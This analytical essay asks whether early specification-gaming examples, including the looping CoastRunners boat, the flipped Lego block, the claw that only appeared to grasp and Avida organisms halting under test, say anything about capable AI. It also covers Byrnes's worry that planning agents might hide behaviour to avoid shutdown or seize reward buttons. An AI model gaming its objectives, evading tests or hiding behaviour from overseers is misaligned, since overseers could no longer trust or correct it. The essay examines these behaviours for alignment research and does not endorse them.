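# Are early specification gaming examples only weak optimizers exploiting buggy environments?

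## The classical examples and the objection to them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective set for an AI system without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives that definition and compares the behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework, which produces the right answers without learning the material. Many authors call it reward hacking. Since the 1990s researchers have reported it in evolved creatures, game-playing programs and simulated robots, and by 2020 the DeepMind group had gathered around 60 examples. None of these classical cases involves a system built on a language model. Writers on AI safety often cite them as early evidence of how more capable systems will behave. Sceptics answer that they provide little evidence about anything more capable,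 because the learners were narrow and weak and the environments were buggy.

Most of the cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room and receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. If r₁, r₂, … r_T are the rewards in one attempt, training favours policies with a high expected total r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, often with later rewards given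 less weight. In the basic version of the method, the designer's wishes affect the agent only through that sum.

The proxy reward is the score a policy is trained to maximize, and the intended objective is what the designer wanted that score to represent. Specification gaming happens when a policy does well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended objective.

Evolutionary search produces the same result by a different method. The program repeatedly scores a population of candidate designs, discards the poor scorers and makes altered copies of the good ones. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which the candidates were circuits on a board of reconfigurable switches and the aim was a steady 25 kHz oscillation. The experimenters deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit would ordinarily need to keep time. Their scoring gave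 some credit for any output and sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds. The near-perfect winning circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory.

### The boat, the block and the claw

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is probably the best-known case. OpenAI was training agents on a range of games, including CoastRunners, a web game in which the player races a boat round a course. Players understand the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games with the score as the reward.

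The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, but its average score was about 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

Later accounts have confused some of these details. Dharna and colleagues present CoastRunners as an Atari game, which it was not. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, a bonus that designers add for intermediate steps because rewarding only the final outcome would give the agent too little to learn from. According to OpenAI, however, the points were the game's ordinary scoring, which it used unchanged.

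The mathematics of reward shaping still explains why the boat gained reward by circling. Suppose each position s had a value Φ(s), such as the boat's progress along the course, and moving from s to s′ earned Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, these differences sum to zero around any closed loop, so a boat that returned to its starting point would earn nothing overall. Researchers call bonuses of this form potential-based, and adding them to a reward does not change the best policy. The reward for hitting targets that reappear does not have this form. A boat that makes n laps of the lagoon collects 3n targets, so its total keeps growing for as long as the game lasts.

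The Lego case, which Krakovna and colleagues take from Popov and colleagues (2017), involves no such loop. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, so its bottom face pointed upwards. If the two blocks are equally tall, that face is then as high as it would be in a finished stack, so flipping the block earns the same reward as stacking it and is much easier. Krakovna and colleagues list what a fuller specification would have required: the top face of the red block above its bottom face, and the bottom face aligned with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out both conditions, which look obvious only after one has seen the flip.

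One way to avoid a badly written reward is to have a person judge the agent's behaviour instead, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Their agent began by acting at random. Every so often, a person compared two short video clips of its behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal. The system used these choices to build a reward model, an estimate of what the person was looking for, and the agent trained on that. In one task, the goal was for a simulated claw to grasp an object. The person saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the reward model was built from judgments made at that angle, it rewarded the agent for looking as if it had grasped the object.

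In its 2017 post on the project, which Dharna and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators". The phrase describes the effect on the evaluators but leaves open what, if anything, the agent represented about them. The team addressed this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### What the cases were meant to support

People cited these cases for the general problem they illustrate. OpenAI called the boat's circling harmless and amusing in a video game, but drew the lesson that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. It said this often works well but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions.

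Krakovna and colleagues go further and argue that gaming is not a malfunction of the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds the lagoon has done what its developers built it to do, and someone who only wants to compare algorithms on games can count it a success. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised human Go experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. In their view, whether an unexpected solution is welcome depends on whether the specification was right.

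They argue that even a slight misspecification may allow an intricate policy that scores well without doing what the designer intended. A poor algorithm may fail to find that policy and settle for something closer to the designer's intent, while a very good one may find it. The same error can therefore do more damage as algorithms improve, so designers have to get better at specifying tasks just to keep the damage from growing.

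Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use these cases in a longer argument about artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They cite agents that exploited bugs in their training environments, and the claw example, as evidence that hand-written rewards and human judgement can both go wrong even in very simple settings. They extrapolate that a policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most reward through illegal manipulation, and that one rewarded for novel scientific findings might earn the most by falsifying data.

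They then introduce situational awareness, a policy's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. Such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in the reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. This later worry is about gaming that supervisors cannot see, unlike the example of the burning boat, where the problem was plainly visible.

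The three cases support only part of this argument. They show that gaming can arise without anyone designing for it, and under human judgement as well as under a written rule. They do not show that better learners game more, because each is reported as one learner on one task, with no weaker or stronger learner for comparison. For that step, Ngo and colleagues cite separate experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022, while Krakovna and colleagues say only that a very good algorithm "might" find what a poorer one misses. The objection applies to this step from the boat to a capable system.

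### The objection

As a numbered argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. The learners in the classical cases had no world model (no internal or supplied model that predicts what follows from an action, so that plans can be tried before acting) and no grasp of the purpose behind the reward.
2. They were weak optimizers.
3. Their environments were plainly defective.
4. Behaviour produced under conditions 1 to 3 says little about capable systems.

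Premise 1 is intuitively appealing. Anyone watching the boat can quickly see that it isn't racing, but the agent had only a score to go by and no information about what a race is. OpenAI came close to making the same point when it suggested that an agent trained to imitate people would have finished the course, because nearly all people try to.

Premise 2 is hard for the sceptic to use. If Krakovna and colleagues are right that poor algorithms tend to miss loopholes, then the discovery of loopholes by weak learners is a reason to worry more about strong ones. The sceptic needs to argue instead that weakness causes gaming. One such argument is that weak learners game because they cannot manage the real task, and that a stronger learner would do what the designer wanted. This fits the Lego block fairly well, since flipping the block is easier than stacking it. It also fits the claw, because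 a real grasp would have looked like a grasp too. It does not fit the boat, because circling the lagoon scored higher than any normal completion of the course, and a more skilful racer trained on the same score could still have scored higher by circling.

The repairs were small, which supports premise 3. Depth cues fixed the claw problem, and two further conditions would have ruled out the flip. But none of the three cases depended on a software bug. CoastRunners awarded its points as usual, a real brick turned upside down would raise the same face, and a real camera can be blocked in the same way. Another example in the DeepMind post fits better. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The boat, block and claw environments were "defective" only in the sense that people chose the reward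 or the camera angle badly. This criticism of the designers helps the sceptic only if the designers of capable systems will choose better.

The first three premises are claims about particular systems, and one can check them case by case. Premise 4 is a claim about what explains those systems' behavior. Someone can accept that the boat agent knew nothing about racing and still deny that its ignorance explains the circling. They could argue that it circled simply because circling earned points.

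People use the objection to support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The modest conclusion is that the cases are uninformative, so hearing about the boat should not change the probability someone assigns to gaming by capable systems. The optimistic conclusion is that capability eliminates gaming, because a system that understands what a race is will race.

Premises 1 to 4 support the modest conclusion. The optimistic conclusion also requires that a system which understands the purpose will act on it even when doing something else would earn a higher proxy reward. Sceptics cannot use classical cases such as the boat to support this premise, because they have already dismissed those cases as evidence about capable systems.

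### Who has made it

The numbered version of the objection is a reconstruction. Four works discussed below each state part of it, but none states all of it, and two raise it in order to reject it. The version tested here may therefore be weaker than the one a committed sceptic would defend.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), comes closest to a signed statement of the objection. Turner, whose doctoral work was on reinforcement learning theory, uses the boat as an example of behavior that resembles what people fear from future AI but has a different cause. He says the boat circled because training directly reinforced circling. People who fear that a future AI will try to maximize its own reward signal usually do not expect training to have reinforced that. They fear it will result from misgeneralization, meaning that what the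 AI learned in training carries over to new situations in a way nobody intended. Calling both behaviors reward hacking does not make the boat evidence that a future AI will misgeneralize in this way.

Turner's objection relies on premise 4 but not on premises 1 to 3. He does not say that the learner was weak or the game buggy, and his point would also hold for a much stronger learner. It seems right within its limits. Anyone who argues from the boat to an AI that has reward as its goal needs to explain how one leads to the other. But much of the DeepMind post's argument and the stock-market example in Ngo and colleagues do not require such a goal. If manipulation earns more reward during training, training makes manipulation more likely, by the same mechanism that produced the circling. Turner's criticism does not address that inference. He also says explicitly that he is not offering a positive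 argument that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is easy.

In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, a response to the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, Fodor (2020) makes an objection about game-playing AI that resembles premise 3. Ord had treated programs that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score as a proof of concept for general agents. Fodor replies that such games are highly simplified environments with few possible actions and a clear measure of success, while the real world offers a vast number of actions and often no clear measure. He is disputing evidence about capability, not discussing specification gaming. A sceptic about the boat example could use the same reasoning, since results in a toy world, good or bad, may not carry over to the real one. But the reasoning also counts against the sceptic, because where no clear measure of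 success exists, designers have to rely on proxies even more heavily than OpenAI did with CoastRunners.

The remaining two statements come from people who cite the cases as warnings. Krakovna and colleagues raise premise 3, writing that examples that exploit simulator bugs can seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. They answer that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption behind it, and that designers make false assumptions outside simulators too.

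Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, argue that foundation models, the large models trained on vast amounts of human-made text and other data, often supply more sophisticated ways to game specifications. They state premise 1 and the optimistic conclusion as a hope one might have had, which they reject. The hope was that the old failures were symptoms of "brittle" AI, narrow systems without the context to understand why their behaviour was undesirable, and that foundation models would approach problems more as people do. A collection of anecdotes chosen for their surprise can show that this hope sometimes fails, but not how often.

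This hope predates the models it is now applied to. OpenAI's 2016 post proposed training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward function, one that prioritizes finishing the race because that is the usual goal in such games. The post also gave an example of how this could go wrong. An agent trained on many racing games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

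## Which learners had a world model, and whether it matters

Premise 1 of the objection is that the learners had no world model and did not understand the purpose behind the reward. The first claim is easier to check because it concerns how engineers built each system.

A model-free learner learns which actions earn reward without predicting what they will do to its surroundings. Many such learners also estimate a value, the total reward to expect from the present position onwards, but this single number doesn't predict where the boat will be after a left turn. Other systems contain a learned world model, a network that takes the current situation and a proposed action and predicts the next situation. The system can practise on these predictions or use them to compare plans. A program that searches with a perfect simulator doesn't need to learn a model, because it can run the environment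 itself. It saves the current state, tries some actions, records the outcome, then restores the saved state and tries something else. Chess programs look ahead this way, using the rules of chess.

Most of the well-known cases were model-free. Dharna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners boat and the claw as products of trial-and-error training and mention no model of the environment in either. They add two cases from games with several agents, which they describe the same way. In the war game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back. The agents learned to leave the enemy alive, wait for its shields to recover and shoot them down again. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

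Two other cases do not fit the premise. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that planned its moves by running the game ahead of time. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom.

| Case | Kind of system | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Model-free | The game's points |
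| Claw that seemed to grasp | Model-free | A reward model built from human judgements |
| StarCraft II shields | Model-free | Damage to enemy units |
| Hide-and-seek box riding | Model-free | Finding the other team, or staying hidden from it |
| Evolved radio | Evolutionary search, no model | Measurements of a real circuit |
| Tetris player (2013) | Search with a perfect simulator | Memory values that rose while a person played |
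| Doom agent (2018) | Learned world model | Time survived inside the model |

The claw counts as model-free even though its system contained a learned reward model, because that model estimated what a person would prefer, not what would happen next. So the sceptic is right about most of the list. The last two rows show whether a world model would have made a difference.

### Tetris with the emulator as the model

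Murphy's paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was real. It describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with only 2,048 bytes of general working memory. Games store the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in that memory. The program records the memory while a person plays briefly, then looks for lists of memory locations whose values tend to go up. It ignores the picture and the sound.

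It compares these lists in dictionary order. Super Mario Bros., for example, stores progress as a pair (world, level). The pair (2, 1) comes after (1, 4), even though its level number is lower, because the world number is compared first. The program finds many such orderings and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and the end of the recording. Murphy assumed that winning always means some value goes up. The proxy reward is a weighted tally of rising memory values, and the intended objective is to play the game well.

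The program chooses its moves with an emulator, software that reproduces the console. The emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same saved state always lead to the same result. The program keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of presses 50 to 800 frames long (at most about 13 seconds of play). For every 10 frames of actual play, or a sixth of a second, it runs all 40 futures after each of 40 possible next moves, 1,600 trial runs in total, and commits to the move with the best prospects. The program then discards the worst futures and replaces some of them with altered copies of the best one.

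In Tetris, Murphy's program paused the game to avoid losing. Pausing is sensible under this scoring, since the values the program tracks cannot fall while the game is paused. The program did not pause out of ignorance of Tetris's mechanics, because the emulator returned the exact result of every sequence of button presses it tested. A better search might have delayed the pause by stacking the pieces more skilfully, but pausing would still have been an option whenever a loss was near.

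Something similar happened while Murphy was tuning the program. Sometimes all the candidate futures came to contain no button presses. The console's memory includes frame counters and a marker for the position in the music, which rise without any input, so waiting registered as progress. Murphy responded by limiting how much weight any one sequence of presses could gain and keeping some of the futures random.

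One of the program's failures fits the sceptic's view. In the second level of Super Mario Bros., early versions jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins, which raised the score, and then kept jumping against a wall until time ran out. Turning back would have led to more progress and more points, but the program did not look far enough ahead to find that route. Looking further ahead would have helped with this planning failure, but it would not have made the pause a worse option.

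Murphy said in the abstract of a talk on the project that the approach worked on dozens of games without modification, and he called some of the results "hilariously bad".

### Doom inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of a Doom task played by an agent that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's numbers, and whether the agent was about to die, from the current numbers and the agent's action. These predictions formed a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary method to train a controller, the part that picks the actions, entirely inside the imitation. The controller had 1,088 adjustable weights, compared with about 6.1 million in the two networks combined.

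In the task, monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room and the agent must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that, in some rounds, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Moving can't do either of these things in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that their model was an approximation that went wrong in situations unlike the recordings it had learned from. Training pushed the controller towards those situations because the score was higher there. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They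 write that policies like this one look good in the model but fail in the actual game.

The model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. At 0.10, the lowest temperature tested, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a policy that acts at random. But at that setting the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller never learned to dodge. That is a different problem from learning to put fireballs out. At 1.15, the model was noisier and harder than the real game, and tricks that relied on its errors worked less reliably. The controller averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later paper on the same experiment, reports the same real-game average. At 1.30, the model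 was too hard to learn much from, and the real-game average fell to 753.

This case contradicts the claim that the learners had no world model, but it also supports the sceptic. The researchers wanted an agent that survives in Doom and they rewarded survival, so the reward was fine and the flaw was in the model. If the model had reproduced Doom exactly, the agent would have had no disappearing fireballs to exploit. A sceptic can fairly say that the gaming here came from ignorance of the environment and that a better world model would have prevented it.

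Ha and Schmidhuber describe how such a fix might work on harder tasks. The controller plays the real game, the researchers add the new recordings to the model's training data, and the controller trains again in the improved model. A controller that relied on putting out fireballs would die early in its first real round, and the recording of that round would help correct the model. The same loop would not stop the boat from circling, because the real game awards points for it.

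The sceptic could fairly add that the Doom controller is a poor example of planning, because it reacts to each frame with a fixed formula and does not compare possible futures while it plays. Its training did, however, test whole policies in the model before any of them reached the game. Murphy's program is the cleaner counterexample, because it compared futures at every move and its model contained no errors that mattered.

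### What a perfect planner would do with the boat

A small calculation distinguishes gaming caused by a bad model from gaming caused by the objective. The numbers are invented, and the setup is much simpler than CoastRunners. Suppose a target in the lagoon gives 1 point every 4 steps for as long as the boat circles. The boat can instead finish the race in 20 steps, hitting five targets, one every 4 steps, and collecting a 10-point bonus at the end. The discount is 0.99 per step, so a point arriving t steps from now counts for 0.99ᵗ points today.

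Circling forever is worth

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4.

Finishing is worth

(0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + 0.99¹⁶ + 0.99²⁰) + 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 4.4 + 8.2 = 12.6.

A planner with a perfect model of the water, the boat and the targets would calculate both totals and choose to circle. A model-free learner might need thousands of attempts to discover the lagoon, while the planner could choose it on the first run. Both end up circling there because the objective gives that behavior the higher value. So this kind of gaming does not require ignorance of the environment.

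Both routes earn the same reward for the first 20 steps. After that, finishing earns a bonus of 10, while more circling is again worth 24.4 from that point. To make finishing the better choice, the designer would therefore need to raise the bonus above 24.4 or use targets that do not come back.

In this example, a planner does what the designer wanted only if it is short-sighted. A planner that looked only 20 steps ahead would count 4.4 for circling and 12.6 for finishing, so it would race. A planner with a discount factor below about 0.976 per step would also race.

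A sceptic might answer that any designer who had done the calculation would have set a larger bonus. That is reasonable, but the fault is then the designer's rather than the learner's, so the objection belongs under premise 3. We also cannot tell from the example how often real objectives have this shape, although the CoastRunners objective did.

### A model of the environment is not a model of the designer

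The sceptic's best answer is to give up the first half of premise 1 and rely on the second. A model of the environment's dynamics predicts what will happen after each action, but not which outcomes the designer wanted. The perfect planner in the boat example forecasts every wave exactly but has no information that the course is for racing. Nothing in Murphy's emulator, which reproduces Tetris byte for byte, represents the fact that people play to keep going and that pausing forever defeats the point.

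This version of the premise fits the cases much better. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents did not know this was undesirable and were only maximizing the feedback they received.

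The claw is a slight complication, because its reward model did represent a person's wishes, and the gaming happened where that representation was wrong. The sceptic can reply that the reward model had captured the person's judgements about video clips but not the purpose behind them. On this view the remedy is again a better model, this time of the person, which would have distinguished a grasp from the appearance of one.

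Even if the boat's planner also had a perfect model of the designer and could predict that circling would disappoint them, the two totals would still be 24.4 and 12.6. The prediction would change the choice only if the agent gave weight to the designer's disappointment. Whether understanding the designer's purpose does change behaviour is an empirical question, and we can't settle it with the systems in the table because none of them had that understanding.

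### Byrnes on agents that plan toward reward

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a better world model would make gaming more dangerous in one class of future agents. Byrnes, who works on the safety of model-based reinforcement learning, was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They expect the next generation of AI to learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human data. They suggested that a neural network could define the reward by combining real-world measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mixture when the user gives feedback.

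Byrnes replies that an agent could raise each of these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. If the user's feedback counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. He thinks letting the system choose between many such rewards does not help if they all have the same problem.

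So far this is the boat's problem in a larger setting, and Byrnes cites CoastRunners as an example. He thinks reinforcement learning has worked so well despite the problem because people fix failures as they see them. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. For the boat, they could add waypoints along the course or delete the targets. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while.

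He thinks the loop will break once an agent can plan well enough in the real world. Such an agent could predict that its programmers will switch it off if they see certain behaviour. It could then plan to avoid being switched off, for instance by hiding the behaviour.

Byrnes also responds to the sceptic's best answer, arguing that an agent can have an accurate model of human wishes and use it only as information for its own plans. For example, someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but that knowledge alone does not make the observer want to join the queue or want Ahmed to be served. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to believe because most humans have built-in social drives, which a reward made of heart rates and step counts would not supply.

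Byrnes limits his argument to systems that get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning, which helps the sceptic, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet invented the powerful version he has in mind. He excludes the language models of the time because, he says, their behaviour came overwhelmingly from imitating human text. If such a model seems kind, he counts that as some evidence that it is. The post contains no experiment, and the strength of its argument depends on whether future agents will work as he describes.

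Commenters disagreed with him on two main points. One suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build very capable agents. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, became superhuman in games whose rules leave almost nothing to exploit. An agent trained on messier tasks might learn to produce papers that look right and code that passes its tests without working, and its abilities would then stall. If so, developers will not build dangerous planners until they have largely solved gaming.

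Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. The owner of an AI gives it $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal and checks for lawbreaking before pressing. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards would become very good at making money without anyone having solved specification gaming in general, and the method would work until the agent could seize the button. The commenter objected that having humans do the grading loses much of the value of automation, and that protecting the button from a capable agent would require solving a large part of the problem. The two also disagreed about how much valuable work people can check. Byrnes thought that checking would work for profits but fail for research on AI safety, where experts have long been persuaded by arguments that turned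 out to be wrong.

Another commenter thought that Byrnes put too much weight on gaming. In Byrnes's account, the agent compares plans using a learned value function, which estimates how good each outcome is, and receives the actual reward only afterwards. The commenter expected these estimates to go wrong in strange new situations, regardless of the reward. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning will usually correct such errors by acting on them and receiving a lower reward than it expected. He allowed two exceptions: actions that nobody can undo, such as the agent editing its own reward function, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The second exception requires foresight, because an agent can hardly set out to avoid a situation it cannot predict.

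## Whether gaming requires intent

People tend to describe the boat, the claw and the Tetris program as having cheated or tricked their judges. According to the second half of premise 1, these learners did not understand the purpose behind the reward. If so, that description is wrong, and a sceptic may conclude that the cases were never examples of what people fear from advanced AI. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how much intent gaming requires.

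Gaming is *selected* when training or evolution made a behaviour common because it had scored well, which does not require the agent to predict anything. Gaming is *chosen* when the agent predicts that a behaviour will score well and does it for that reason. It is *knowing* when the agent also represents the fact that its designer does not want the behaviour.

Changing the score without retraining the agent would show whether training selected the gaming behavior or the agent chose it. If the targets in the lagoon stopped giving points, a boat with a fixed policy would keep circling until further training changed it. Murphy's Tetris program scores its possible futures before every move, so if someone gave it a score that fell during a pause, it would stop pausing at its next decision. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes the optimization that happens in training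 from the optimization an agent performs on its own actions. Only the second continues once training ends, though in people both happen at once because they keep learning.

By this test, most of the classical cases are selected gaming, including the boat, the claw, the evolved radio and the Doom controller. The Tetris pause is chosen gaming. Some model-free learners are hard to classify as one or the other, because they store an estimate of the reward that will follow each action and take the action with the highest estimate. This is a very thin kind of expectation, since the learner doesn't predict the events that lead to the reward. None of the cases is knowing gaming. Even in the claw case, only the training process used the reward model.

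### How reinforcement spreads an exploit

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same situation and either does what the designer intended or, with probability p, uses an exploit. Early in training the agent acts more or less at random, so p is small but above zero. After each batch of attempts, an update makes the better-rewarded actions more probable.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, one adjustable number θ sets the probability through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and the average change in θ from one update is

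α × p × (1 − p) × (reward from the exploit − reward from the intended behaviour),

where α is the size of the learning step. Suppose the exploit earns 10 points more, α is 0.1, and the agent starts by using the exploit in 1 percent of attempts. After about 110 updates it uses the exploit half the time, and after about 110 more it uses it 99 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real network has many more weights and much noisier data, but the same pressure acts on it.

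No term in the formula depends on whether the designer would object or whether the agent expects the reward. The exploit becomes more likely because it sometimes occurs and earns more reward than other behaviour. If p is zero, the change is also zero, because training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (Ringer, 2022) describes this process from the agent's side. In the standard setup, the network never receives the reward as an input. The training program calculates it after the attempts are over and uses it to change the weights. If the agent were conscious, Ringer suggests, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, pass out, and wake again slightly altered. He therefore compares training to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the others, and rejects the familiar comparison with a dog that learns to sit because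 it likes biscuits. The dogs in his version eventually sit on command without ever having had a biscuit.

The breeding comparison fits evolutionary search better than it fits neural networks. A commenter on Ringer's post pointed out that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, favours solutions surrounded by a wide region of fairly good ones over better solutions that stand alone, so it does not pick freely among all possible networks. The data the agent trains on also changes as the agent changes. Training may therefore miss an exploit that would have scored very well, but this does not imply that the agent has a motive.

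### The organisms that stopped replicating when tested

One case from digital evolution looks so much like deception that it somewhat challenges this account. It appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. It happened in Avida, software that maintains a population of short programs, called organisms, which copy themselves with occasional errors. An organism that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives runs faster, and so replicates sooner.

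Charles Ofria, who directed the laboratory behind Avida, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, work that Lehman and colleagues connect with research that Wilke, Ofria and others published in 2001. To study robustness to harmful mutations separately from the advantage of replicating quickly, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

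Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to halt when they received those numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and back in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Discover (2005) had reported the episode earlier, in an article on the laboratory, and quoted Ofria as saying of the organisms, "they said, 'Let's play dead.'" In the magazine's version the organisms stopped processing numbers, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that they stopped replicating. Either response could have let a mutant pass, because a mutant only had to be no faster than its parent.

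Selection is enough to explain why the organisms behaved one way under inspection and another way afterwards. If a mutation made an organism faster, Ofria's procedure deleted the organism unless its code happened to halt on the test numbers, so the only fast organisms left were those the procedure could not detect. Most of us would infer that a person who behaved this way knew about the inspection, but there is very little in these organisms that could know anything. In another Avida experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the ancestral organism was 50 instructions long.

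Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still went up, because the organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that performed a calculation half the time had an even chance of getting through. Suppose 100 such mutants arise, 50 survive the test, and the survivors replicate 1.5 times as fast as their parents on average. Over two parental generations, 100 unmutated organisms double twice and become 400. The 50 survivors double three times in the same period and also become 400. Two generations later there are 1,600 of the old type and 3,200 of the new. (The sum ignores later mutations, each of which would trigger another test.)

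Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

This case supports the sceptic. If a few dozen instructions can produce something that looks like deception, then such behaviour is poor evidence of intent. I think that is correct, and it also applies to alarming stories about newer systems. But the case also shows that behaviour can defeat a test without any intent behind it. Selection could not adapt to a test in advance, however. It needed many encounters with Ofria's first procedure, and then many more with his second.

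### What selection reveals about an agent's goals

The sceptic's stronger objection is that classical cases like the boat show what training selects, but give no evidence about the goals a capable agent will have. If the fear is of an AI that schemes, the sceptic argues, those goals are what matter.

Turner's criticism of the boat example draws on an argument he made two years earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that training by reward does not generally produce such agents. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computations led up to the act, such as spotting trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later learns what the button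 does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thought about the button. Pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing buttons, and less trash would reach the bin.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner thinks this is not enough to conclude that it should produce agents that want reward. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that want reward.

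He gives a similar answer to the theorems proving that certain learning methods converge on the highest-reward policy. If their conditions held for people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the far side of the world. The conditions do not hold in practice, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

Ringer illustrates the gap between reward and goal with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a game in which the agent earned reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand side of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the agent still went right. Training had rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so the researchers could distinguish them only by altering the levels. The boat's laps are ambiguous in the same way, because a policy that responded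 to the targets could trace the same circle as one that simply kept turning in that part of the lagoon.

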